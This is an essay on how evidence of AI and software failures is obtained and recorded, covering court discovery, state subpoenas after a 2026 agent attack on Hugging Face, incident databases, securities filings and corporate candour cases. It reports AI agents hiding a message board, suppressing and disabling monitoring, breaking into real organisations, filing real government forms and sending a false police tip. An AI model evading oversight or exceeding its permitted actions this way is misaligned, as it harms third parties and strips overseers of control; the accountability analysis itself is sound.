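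Their clearest evidence comes from TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. Defendants wanted to inspect its source code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of the 24 proceedings where the parties disputed access. In a 2015 California case, the appeals court thought published descriptions of the method and validation studies were enough. The developer had produced much of that evidence himself and had a financial interest in the program.

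A New Jersey court reached the opposite conclusion in 2021. The defendant pointed to a similar program, FST, whose code experts had already inspected. They had found that it left out some of the genetic data, which the published method did not reveal and which could overstate the likelihood of guilt. Without an earlier court order releasing FST's code, the defendant could not have used this example to show why access mattered.

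These cases involved forensic software in criminal trials, so the proportion of refusals can't predict how judges will rule on chatbot logs. The New York Times won a very large sample of such logs, but it has far more money for lawyers than most families do. An earlier draft by Cen and colleagues cites a warning about the proportionality limit in Rule 26. The limit can protect poorer litigants from an opponent's spending, but it can also let a wealthy defendant withhold evidence by calling it too expensive to produce.

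The paper lists seven things that claimants often lack: access to models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. The last three are easy to overlook. Even with free use of OpenAI's models, the reviewers of the July breach could not read all the transcripts. A family that obtained the same transcripts would have to pay for computing and find experts who do not depend on AI companies for work.

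Cen and colleagues also argue that one kind of access can sometimes replace another. A claimant who isn't allowed to copy a model's weights might learn as much from the relevant logs, permission to send the model many test questions, and enough computing power to run them. They propose that judges weigh relevance, proportionality and reasonable alternatives, and base what the claimant needs on the legal claim. Someone claiming that a chatbot encouraged a suicide might need the full conversation and the model's safety settings, but not the weights.

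Substitution has limits when the developer has since updated or withdrawn the model. Claimants also face an obstacle when the business they are suing bought its AI from another company, because courts give those who are not parties to a lawsuit more protection from demands for evidence. A shopper suing a retailer, for example, would have to get the files from the developer, which is not a defendant.

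Winning access does not necessarily inform the public either. According to Cen and colleagues, disclosure that revealed clear flaws often led to settlements. A settlement may be good for the claimant, but the evidence can remain confidential, and the next victim then has to start again. Claimants can sometimes bring such evidence into open court, as in the Tesla trial covered in a later section.

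### The subpoenas after the July breach

Government lawyers can avoid the Catch-22 because they can issue investigative subpoenas before they sue anyone. A series of official inquiries followed the July breach and went well beyond the seven questions OpenAI had let its outside reviewers answer. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) also lists investigations by Montana and Florida, and notes that nearly everything public about the incident came from three reports and a conference talk, mostly by the companies involved.

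| Inquiry | Date in 2026 | Method | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition of 15 states | August | Letter | Transparency about the breach |
| Alabama | Announced 24 August | Subpoena with 16 requests | The breach, similar incidents and staff concerns |
| Senate subcommittee | September | Letter with 16 questions and a request for documents | OpenAI's decisions and internal communications |
| Federal Trade Commission | Reported 30 September | Investigation | OpenAI and other developers |
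| California | Subpoena on 30 September, lawsuit on 16 November | Subpoena, then lawsuit | Model security and loss of control |

The most detailed public example is the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), which requires all documents on the breach and the tests that led to it, including those on OpenAI's safety measures and the unreleased model. It also covers any other incident in which OpenAI's models broke into a computer system. OpenAI must preserve everything relevant and report any loss immediately. If a document has been destroyed, OpenAI must state who destroyed it, when, how and why. It must also list each document it withholds as privileged, so the state can challenge the claim without first reading the document.

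One request is for the name of every employee who raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing. The names could lead investigators to their best witnesses, but the request also requires the company to compile a list of its internal critics. Nguyen and colleagues report that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its processes. It would be safer to let employees contact the state directly.

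The subpoena's technical instructions suit office documents better than AI logs. Unless the state agrees otherwise, OpenAI must turn each page into an image, provide searchable text with it, and put no more than 1,000 images in a folder. If the reviewers' roughly 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens each, and a page held 650 tokens, they would fill about ten million pages and at least 10,000 folders. The original files and the software to read them would be more useful to investigators.

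The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that the subpoena relies only on a consumer-protection law. State officials can use such laws to investigate AI incidents without a specialised agency, but they must connect the incident to deceptive or unfair business practices. This requirement could shift an investigation from why a model misbehaved to what the company promised.

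Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, began an inquiry in September. He complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*) and criticized the limited visibility given to outside reviewers (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). He made his request by letter, with a deadline of 1 October. Because the letter was not a subpoena, OpenAI faced political pressure to answer but no automatic legal penalty for refusing.

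California used a subpoena, but its complaint alleges that it still did not get the full record. By the state's account, OpenAI supplied public material, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Smalley reported the allegation that OpenAI would not give details of every incident it knew about. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

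These are one side's allegations. OpenAI responded that it had investigated extensively and openly, had worked constructively with the attorney general, and was being singled out for a problem that every major AI developer had found. If the figure is right, the subpoena revealed more than 50 incidents that the public had not known about, but not what happened in most of them.

The lawsuit gives California more leverage, because a judge can now settle disputes over what OpenAI must produce and punish it for disobeying an order. OpenAI still holds the original records and will conduct most of the searches. Copies deposited with an independent party before the breach would have let the state check whether the search results were complete.

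Courts may be unable to obtain some evidence because an AI agent kept it from being recorded. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that the complaint cites an October disclosure by OpenAI, which had found that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

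## What AI incident databases can record without the logs

Most people who want to learn from AI incidents have neither a subpoena nor an agreement with the developer, so they use public databases, whose editors work from news stories, court filings and company statements. These databases depend heavily on what journalists find out, because no broad US law requires developers to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*).

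### Four databases

Anyone can submit a source to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and an editor decides whether it describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for editors: whether there was a specific event, whether an identifiable AI system was involved, whether the system helped cause the event, whether anyone suffered harm or narrowly escaped it, and whether at least one source supports the essential details. Editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

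This test excludes some important warnings. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm, so the AIID would usually leave out a case in which a built-in safeguard stopped an agent. The guide also excludes most errors confined to testing. The hidden message board that OpenAI's agents set up in May 2026 would probably not have qualified before the agents attacked Hugging Face, even if OpenAI had disclosed it publicly.

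The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, intended as an evidence base for policymakers, relies mostly on software that searches the news and groups articles about the same event. In 2025 the monitor was adding about 330 reports a month, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) is an independent collection that takes submissions from the public.

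MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs a site where companies can confidentially report attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with a model. Companies can give MITRE technical details that they would not give a newspaper, but the public cannot read or check those details.

The AIID has more than doubled in two years. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports just over 750 incidents, and *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) reports 1,597 in a copy from 27 July 2026. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merges the AIID with AIAAIC and the OECD monitor and reports 9,001 incidents since 2016.

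| Database | Who submits | What counts | Evidence required | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Anyone; editors decide | Alleged harm or near miss in which AI played a part | At least one source | 1,597 incidents in July 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Mostly software that searches the news | Actual harm; hazards also listed | News reports | 6,129 incidents since 2016 that the AIID and AIAAIC lack |
| AIAAIC | Anyone; editors decide | Sudden public event that does or could do harm | Public information | 2,872 incidents since 2016, combined with the AIID |
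| MITRE | Companies, in confidence | Attacks on AI systems | The submitter's account | Not public |

### From a news story to Incident 1695

In August 2026 Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, reported on a patient who had let AI software transcribe a first appointment with a urologist. The software added a false claim that the patient took illegal drugs. By 18 September, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* listed the story as Incident 1695.

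An editor who follows the guide saves the full text of the story, checks that the database does not already include the event, and writes a cautious title, in this case one stating that the software "reportedly" added the claim. The editor then writes a description of about 500 characters and names the developer, the business using the system and the people harmed, as far as the source supports this.

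A news story of this kind rarely includes what an investigator would need next:

- the recording of the appointment, if anyone kept it, to hear what the patient said
- the raw transcript and the first draft of the note, to tell whether the software misheard a word or invented the claim while summarising
- the exact version of the software, and of any other company's model that it runs on
- the note's edit history, to find out whether the doctor read the draft before approving it
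- the supplier's complaints and change logs, to see whether other patients had the same problem

Better audio could fix a misheard word, but an invented claim calls for a better model, and an unread draft calls for a stricter rule on checking. The clinic and the supplier presumably hold most of the evidence of which error occurred, but the AIID has no field to record who holds it.

A database entry usually comes too late to save the logs. Among incidents for which Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and the date a database gave the incident, the median gap was 117 days. With that gap, a company that kept logs for 30 days would have deleted those from the start of the harm almost three months before the database date. For a quarter of the incidents, the gap was 485 days or more. There is also often no obvious company to ask for logs, since 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents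 involving malicious use of AI had no named provider or deployer.

### What companies tell their investors

Securities filings seem a promising way to fill these gaps, because US-listed companies can face legal liability for misleading investors. Chincholikar and Chawla tested how often known incidents appear in these filings. They tried to match each of the 1,389 AIID incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 to a listed American company. They excluded incidents involving private or foreign-listed companies, or companies they could not identify with confidence. That left 307 incidents at 21 companies, 238 of them at Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft.

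For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months. The reports identified the event itself for only four incidents, or 1.3%. Three more appeared only through a related lawsuit or investigation. For 278 others, the company had written in general terms about the same kind of technology or harm, and the passage matched both in just 84 of those cases. For the remaining 22, the reports contained nothing related.

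Two of the four disclosures involved large losses. The property company Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for closing its algorithm-driven home-buying business, and General Motors reported $478 million in charges for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving unit.

The main result looks solid. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents with no specific disclosure and found no specific disclosures they had missed. They set out their method before the final analysis, and dropping the five companies with the most incidents changed the result only slightly. The "related legal consequences" category is less reliable, since a second coder disagreed with all three classifications.

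The result does not show that the companies broke the law. They must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and an error that badly disrupts one person's week may have no significant effect on Alphabet's finances. The study also left out press releases and earnings calls, where a company might have discussed the incident. It covered only listed companies, so it excluded OpenAI, which was private.

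Allmendinger and colleagues reached a similar result with a larger set of incidents. Of 1,901 incidents, the companies reported 33, or 1.7%. Half of the incidents were of a type the company had not listed as a risk either before or after the event. AI models did most of the classification, and people checked samples. The two studies share many AIID entries, so they are only partly independent.

Companies warn investors about AI far more than they used to. This growth mostly followed the release of ChatGPT rather than the companies' own failures. When a company began to list a new type of AI risk, it had experienced an incident of that type in the previous year in only 6% of cases.

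*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the US securities regulator define which AI incidents matter to investors, such as systematic model failures and errors that require widespread remedies for customers. Companies would probably then disclose more incidents, but mainly expensive ones.

### Why companies don't contribute

McGregor founded the AI Incident Database (AIID) hoping it would start a system for companies and governments to collect and share incidents. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) admits that this system has not developed and, like the Frontier Model Forum, mainly blames the fear of lawsuits.

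McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing legal risk. This could make products safer, but it could also leave outsiders with less information, since the lawyers would have a reason to remove the details that explain a failure.

McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, where officials already have channels for sharing data and companies feel less threatened. Such a system would cover the break-in at Hugging Face, but not the false medical note or a chatbot that encouraged a suicide.

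The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, has called for a national database to which companies could report (Bloomberg Government, *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, 2025). Wei and Heim examined nine safety-critical American industries and found that eight had reporting systems beyond independent databases (*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, 2025).

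### Compulsory crash reports

The US road safety agency, NHTSA, requires carmakers and operators to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or an advanced driver-assistance system was active at the time or shortly before. This requirement, set by a Standing General Order first issued in 2021, means the agency does not have to rely on journalists to learn of these crashes. NHTSA publishes the data.

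Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three things from the public as confidential business information: the crash narrative, the software version, and whether the system was operating in the conditions it was designed for. NHTSA still sees them. Tesla has often asked NHTSA to withhold its narratives, while Waymo has generally made its own public. A reader of the public file may know that a Tesla hit a fixed object at 20 miles an hour but not what maneuver the car was attempting.

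The order collects reports of minor crashes that no newspaper would cover, in a common format, but companies still differ in how well they detect crashes. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit data back to it will learn of more crashes than one whose cars do not, so better telemetry can make a company look more dangerous. A rule for AI developers would have the same side effect, since a developer with good monitoring would have more to report.

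### Confidential reports from individuals

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects information that companies may not know or may prefer not to report. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a hillside on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration started a reporting programme in 1975, and NASA took over the reports the next year because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them.

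Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report to NASA. Its analysts may phone them for more detail before removing their names and adding the accounts to a public database. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though accidents and crimes do not qualify.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is good at finding near misses and recording how the people involved experienced them. But NASA does not verify most reports, and once it has removed the reporter's name and other identifying details, an investigator cannot easily match the account to flight data or ask the reporter another question.

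An AI version of the pilots' reporting system could collect reports from engineers who thought that colleagues had dismissed an alert too quickly. Keeping an engineer anonymous would be harder than keeping a pilot anonymous, because thousands of pilots fly similar routes, while perhaps a dozen people at one company know about a particular test. Their manager might guess who wrote the report, so the body receiving the reports would have to delay publication or combine several of them.

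Wei and Heim warn against using one system both to learn from mistakes and to punish them. US aviation has many separate reporting channels, and the Federal Aviation Administration alone runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. For AI, a compulsory report from the company and a confidential one from its staff would complement each other, and neither of the bodies collecting them would need to hold the logs.

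### Why a count of entries is not a failure rate

The number of entries about a product depends on four things:

entries = uses × failures per use × share of failures that become public × entries per public failure

Two equally safe chatbots can have very different numbers of entries in an incident database. Suppose each causes harm once in every million conversations. The first has a billion conversations a year and so 1,000 failures. Because it is famous, the press reports 5% of them, which gives 50 entries. The second has 100 million conversations a year and so 100 failures. The press reports 1% of them, which gives one entry.

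Usage is the number outsiders most often lack. Crash researchers can calculate crashes per mile when a company publishes its mileage, but AI developers rarely publish the number of conversations or agent runs by product and version.

Press attention is also uneven, so Atherton and McGregor expect the AIID to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and stories in English. They tell researchers not to compare companies' safety by counting entries unless they have a sound measure of how much each company's systems are used.

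Duplicates can inflate the last term in the formula. The AIID treats a second article or a later lawsuit as another report on the same incident, which prevents the most obvious double counting. But its editors may list a disinformation campaign and one notable event within it as separate incidents. Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has settled how to count a failure that recurs across many users of one model. Under the Standing General Order, more than one company can report the same crash.

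Even the trend in recorded incidents can mislead, because reports of recent incidents are still arriving and editors add old ones in batches. A rise may come from more AI use, more journalists covering the subject or more editors at the database, as well as from more dangerous systems.

Comparing two databases can give a rough estimate of how many incidents are missing from both. Suppose the first lists 200 incidents and the second 150, with 60 in common. The second includes 60 of the first's 200, or 30%. If it also includes 30% of all incidents, the total is 150 ÷ 0.3 = 500. Together, the databases list 290, so 210 are missing from both.

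The method assumes that incidents enter each list independently. Two databases built from news stories violate this assumption because a famous incident tends to enter both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. A confidential channel for staff would be a much better second list. Aviation has sources of this kind for collisions with birds and other wildlife. At least ten systems contribute reports to the main one, and Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of such collisions with commercial aircraft are reported.

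### What weak records can still do

Defenders of the databases argue that preventing incidents often does not require fully reconstructing past ones. McGregor began the AI Incident Database (AIID) because companies had no shared record of one another's mistakes and were repeating them. An August 2026 post on its blog proposes matching past incidents to the uses an organisation is planning, so that it can prepare for failures others have already had.

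Two entries from September 2026, for example, describe police officers, one in California and one in Kansas, who reportedly used the same company's licence-plate readers to track women they knew personally. Neither entry contains much detail about the technology, but together they give a police chief good reason to require a case number for every search and to have someone audit the searches. The Kansas story dates from October 2022, though, so two similar entries in one month do not mean that the misuse is increasing.

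This defence is convincing when the remedy is a simple precaution that does little harm if the diagnosis is wrong. It is weaker when different causes need different repairs, as with the medical note. McGregor can cite the database's use by newspapers, researchers and the OECD, which shows that people find it useful but not that it has prevented a particular failure.

Some evidence from other fields suggests that publicity changes behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Because the operators were required to disclose these records themselves, the study is better evidence for official reporting than for collections of news stories.

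### Fields worth adding

The editors of an incident database cannot obtain the logs, but they could record where the logs are. An entry for the July 2026 breach, with a few extra fields, might read as follows.

| New field | Entry for the July 2026 breach |
|---|---|
| Who holds the evidence | OpenAI: transcripts, alerts and weights. Hugging Face: server logs and recovered sandbox logs |
| Which outsiders have seen it | Three reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, on terms agreed with OpenAI |
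| Is anyone obliged to keep it | Yes, OpenAI, under Alabama's subpoena |
| Basis for the stated motive | Agents' recorded reasoning, mostly read by an OpenAI model |
| Amount of use | About 1,200 agents, of which about 700 joined the attack |

The second field would help readers most. At present, a short description may not distinguish a cause that a company has merely asserted from one that an outsider has checked against the logs. The field should record who the outsider is and who chose them, because "independently reviewed" can describe work by a court's expert or by a consultant the company pays.

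Editors would often have to write that nobody outside the company is known to have seen the evidence. The AI Incident Database's guide discourages routine "unknown" tags, which is sensible for names, but here the gap is useful information. The database has already recorded a similar gap on its page about Facebook's response to a manipulation campaign by a group called The BL, noting that the company had not explained how it would prevent a recurrence.

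Editors have limited time, so they could start with incidents that caused serious harm and send the company a short list of questions when they open an entry. If the company does not reply, the entry could record the date of the request. Researchers reading it a year later would then know that someone had asked while the logs might still have existed.

The databases could also use the same ID number for each incident, so that researchers would not have to merge thousands of overlapping records. Estimating failure rates would still require usage figures from the companies, broken down by product and version. A regulator that already collects incident reports is better placed to demand these figures than a volunteer editor.

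## Are accounts accurate when the developer alone holds the record?

Most entries in an incident database depend on what a company chose to say. If such statements are nearly always accurate, there is little reason to pay a custodian or an investigator to check them. Defenders of developer custody can point to companies that published embarrassing facts about themselves. Critics point to cases in which a technology company held the main record of a failure and gave a false or incomplete account of it. Four of these cases are well documented, two involving self-driving or driver-assistance systems and two involving ordinary software.

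### What Cruise told regulators

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise had nearly all the evidence, including the car's camera footage, its driving data, and more than 100 photos and videos that a contractor took at the scene.

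The company briefed regulators the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel later examined those briefings for Cruise and General Motors, and Cruise (2024) published the firm's report. More than 100 employees, including some who briefed officials, had heard about the dragging before the meetings. Cruise's representatives did not mention it to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) or to NHTSA. They planned to play a 45-second video and answer any questions, but poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three meetings. Cruise did discuss the dragging with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments.

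Cruise showed journalists even less, playing them a clip that stopped just before its taxi hit the woman. It had some excuse at first, because early news stories blamed the taxi for the whole accident and left out the other driver. The clip corrected that mistake but created another false impression, and Cruise kept using it after the full video became available. Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024) quotes a company spokesperson's Slack message: "We have no obligation to share anything with the press."

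NHTSA received the full video within hours of its meeting with Cruise, which is the best evidence that Cruise was not trying to hide the dragging. But people familiar with the footage told reporters that the dragging was easy to miss. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency. It suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October, 22 days after the crash, and Cruise published a detailed account the same day.

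Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, but no regulators. It could not determine which video the DMV had seen. It also could not tell which employees had looked at the photos of the scene, because Cruise's incident database recorded who opened it but not which files they viewed. The firm concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Smith (2024), a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover those at General Motors, which was also the firm's client.

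Ten months after that report, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to NHTSA to influence an investigation. The written report left out the dragging. Cruise agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000, on top of $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to California's utilities commission. The commercial damage was far greater. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that two of Cruise's founders had resigned and that the company was laying off 900 people, about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

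### Data that Tesla said it lacked

On 25 April 2019 a Tesla Model S running Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, went through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour while its driver reached for a dropped phone. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

Angulo and Benavides's family sued and asked for the car's record of the crash. Tesla said it did not have the data. But the plaintiffs had access to the car's Autopilot computer, and a hacker they hired recovered the data from a chip, the Washington Post reported in August 2025. The car had sent a snapshot of the crash to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla then found the snapshot on its servers. Its lawyer called the company's handling of the data clumsy and denied that it had hidden anything.

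The plaintiffs used the data to show the jury what the car's sensors had detected. Tesla argued that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator. In August 2025 jurors found Tesla 33% responsible, and the company owed about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

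Tesla has appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that wants the verdict overturned, listed the case as pending in a federal appeals court that summer. Three state attorneys general also support Tesla. One of them, Alabama's, issued the long subpoena to OpenAI a few weeks later. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the three want the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million, based on Tesla's share of the compensation.

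The jury found the car's design and warnings defective, so the verdict doesn't show whether or how much the missing data hurt Tesla's case. It took years to correct the company's statement, and the plaintiffs could do so only because they had a physical chip to examine. Someone harmed by a chatbot that runs on a developer's servers has no chip to examine.

### Microsoft's uncorrected explanation

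In May and June 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government read the email of senior US officials on Microsoft's servers. The State Department noticed before Microsoft did. Its security staff spotted unusual access to its mail on 15 June, and an alert they had built pointed to the same problem the next day. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains that the alert used a log of mailbox access, which Microsoft provided only to customers who, like the State Department, paid for a premium service. The hackers had broken into the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and victims without the premium service could not have run the same check.

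The hackers had used a stolen signing key to forge credentials that Microsoft's systems accepted as genuine. On 6 September Microsoft published an explanation of the theft. The most probable source, according to ITPro's *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response*, was a crash dump, a copy of memory that a computer saves when a program fails. Microsoft acknowledged in its post that it had no logs of the theft because it had not kept them long enough. According to TechTarget, the board found that Microsoft did not even have evidence that the key had ever been in a crash dump.

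Microsoft told the board in November 2023 that its post was inaccurate, but did not change it until 12 March 2024, and only after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans for a correction. The false explanation was online for just over six months, and Microsoft knew it was wrong for about four of them. Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses about the theft, but still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key when the board published its report.

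No outside record contradicted the explanation. The State Department's logs revealed the break-in but contained nothing about the key. Microsoft corrected the explanation because someone with official standing kept asking and because the company, by the board's account, cooperated fully. The board could not fine Microsoft, so the direct penalty was a severe public report.

### The Post Office as prosecutor

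The worst of the four cases happened in Britain. From 1999 the Post Office equipped its branches with Horizon, accounting software built and run by the technology company Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often prosecuted the person who ran the branch. More than 900 people were prosecuted over 16 years, about 700 of them by the Post Office itself.

The Post Office insisted that Horizon was reliable and that nobody could secretly change a branch's accounts remotely. Fujitsu held much of the evidence against both claims, including a list of known errors, its engineers' support notes and detailed transaction records. Defendants needed this evidence because English courts presume that a computer is working properly unless someone produces evidence to the contrary. They had to get it through the Post Office, which was prosecuting them.

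In 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer, who had given evidence for the prosecution, had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The Post Office stopped using him as a witness, but until 2020 it did not share the barrister's advice with the people it had convicted. In 2015 another engineer, who had left Fujitsu, told the BBC that staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The error records came out through a lawsuit by 555 branch operators. In December 2019 the judge ruled that bugs could cause shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff had been able to change accounts without the branches knowing.

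The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament cancelled hundreds more in 2024. By then, some of those convicted had spent two decades with a criminal record, and others had died. The Post Office settled the lawsuit for £57.75 million. Taxpayers have paid for most of the later compensation, which had passed £1 billion by mid-2025. Police opened a criminal investigation in 2020.

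An AI company could also use its logs to blame someone else. Suppose a bank's AI agent empties a customer's account, and the bank produces a log in which the customer approved the payment. The customer can dispute the log only with evidence from the bank or the agent's developer, and this would be harder if the court presumed the software worked correctly.

### Lies, omissions, mistakes and poor searches

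These companies acted in different ways. A company lies when it knows its statement is false, but it can also mislead people with true statements that leave out something important. It may also be mistaken, or deny having evidence that a proper search would have found.

| What went wrong | How an investigator could tell | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Staff messages written before the statement | Penalties for false statements; protection for staff who report them |
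| Selective disclosure | The full record, compared with what the company released | A duty to state the known harmful facts; an outsider who chooses the extracts |
| Honest error | Dated notes of what staff believed and why | A deadline for corrections, with no penalty for prompt ones |
| Failure to look | A list of the searches the company ran and the systems it left out | A duty to search and to keep logs; an outside test of the search |

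An episode can move between rows as people learn more. Microsoft's crash-dump theory may have been an honest mistake in September 2023, but the company chose to leave it uncorrected after November. The barrister's advice in 2013 made it much harder to describe the Post Office's later silence as a misunderstanding. Cruise's treatment of journalists was selective disclosure, and its written report to NHTSA was worse, given what the company later admitted. On the public evidence, Tesla's denial is consistent with either a bad search or concealment, and the company's internal messages would be the best way to tell which.

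Heavier penalties for lying would not make a company search its logs. They could even discourage searching, since people who have not searched the logs cannot knowingly misstate what is in them. A duty to search would solve this problem. Punishing every mistake would delay the early warnings victims need, because companies would say nothing until they were sure. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that even a candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor build a case.

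An independent copy of the logs would help most with selective disclosure and poor searches. It would help less with lying, because proving a lie usually requires evidence of what people knew, which is more often in staff messages than in a model's transcripts. A copy of Microsoft's logs would not have identified the source of the stolen key, because Microsoft had no log of the theft.

### Disclosures against interest

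AI developers have also disclosed failures that they could have kept quiet, at least for a while. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes models that submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency, but did not name the organisations in its post, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

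According to Hoefer, Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Anthropic reported this shortly before it filed to sell shares to the public, when bad publicity could have been expensive. But going public also gives a company a reason to be candid, because investors can sue over important omissions.

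Anthropic had made a more serious disclosure in July. After OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations. It published the results a week after starting the search. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two victims it had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins. If Anthropic had stayed silent, the victims might never have found out.

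But Anthropic explained on 9 September that the July account was wrong in several ways. The search had missed a set of transcripts that recorded a fourth break-in, from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to think the real internet was part of a simulation. Researchers later reran one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points within its transcript and gave it stronger hints that its targets were real. It usually carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue its task. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models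 believed based on what they wrote.

The July post had also praised the company's newest model for stopping once it identified its target as real. When researchers reran that incident, the model kept attacking in most runs, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

These look like honest errors, made in a hurry and corrected after 41 days, but each made the incidents seem less serious than they were. Outsiders also contributed to the correction. Staff found the missing transcripts while gathering material for METR, which was preparing an independent review. The Office of Rep. Casar had also asked in a letter whether anyone had collected the network logs from these tests, and who was responsible for checking them. Anthropic might well have found and published the errors without this pressure, but we cannot tell from this case whether it would have.

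A developer's account can also be inaccurate because the developer detects the incident late. In July an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The company did not notice until late September and told the police in early October. It could not have given an accurate account in August, however honest it was, because nobody there knew about the tip.

Most of the events that Anthropic disclosed also left traces on other people's computers. The State Department had the visa applications, and the Philadelphia police had the tip. A company that expects someone else to discover an event has good reason to disclose it first. Disclosures about events that only the company could see are better evidence of candour. One example is OpenAI's account of its staff's decision in June to let the tests continue. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with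 its bioweapon filters off* covers another, an Anthropic safety report that corrected the previous one.

Outsiders sometimes have the transcripts first. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 itself and found that in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute published its report on 4 August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October. Because the institute had run the test, Anthropic could not decide whether the public heard about the incident.

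### The selection problem

The four scandals show that companies sometimes misstate what is in their records, but not how often they do. People usually discover that a company's account is false only by comparing it with other evidence. In the Tesla case, that took a lawsuit, a surviving chip and a capable hacker. If any of these had been missing, Tesla's denial might still stand, and the case would look like one where the company told the truth.

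The number of false accounts that the public knows about depends on several things:

known false accounts = incidents × share misstated × share with other evidence × share that someone checks

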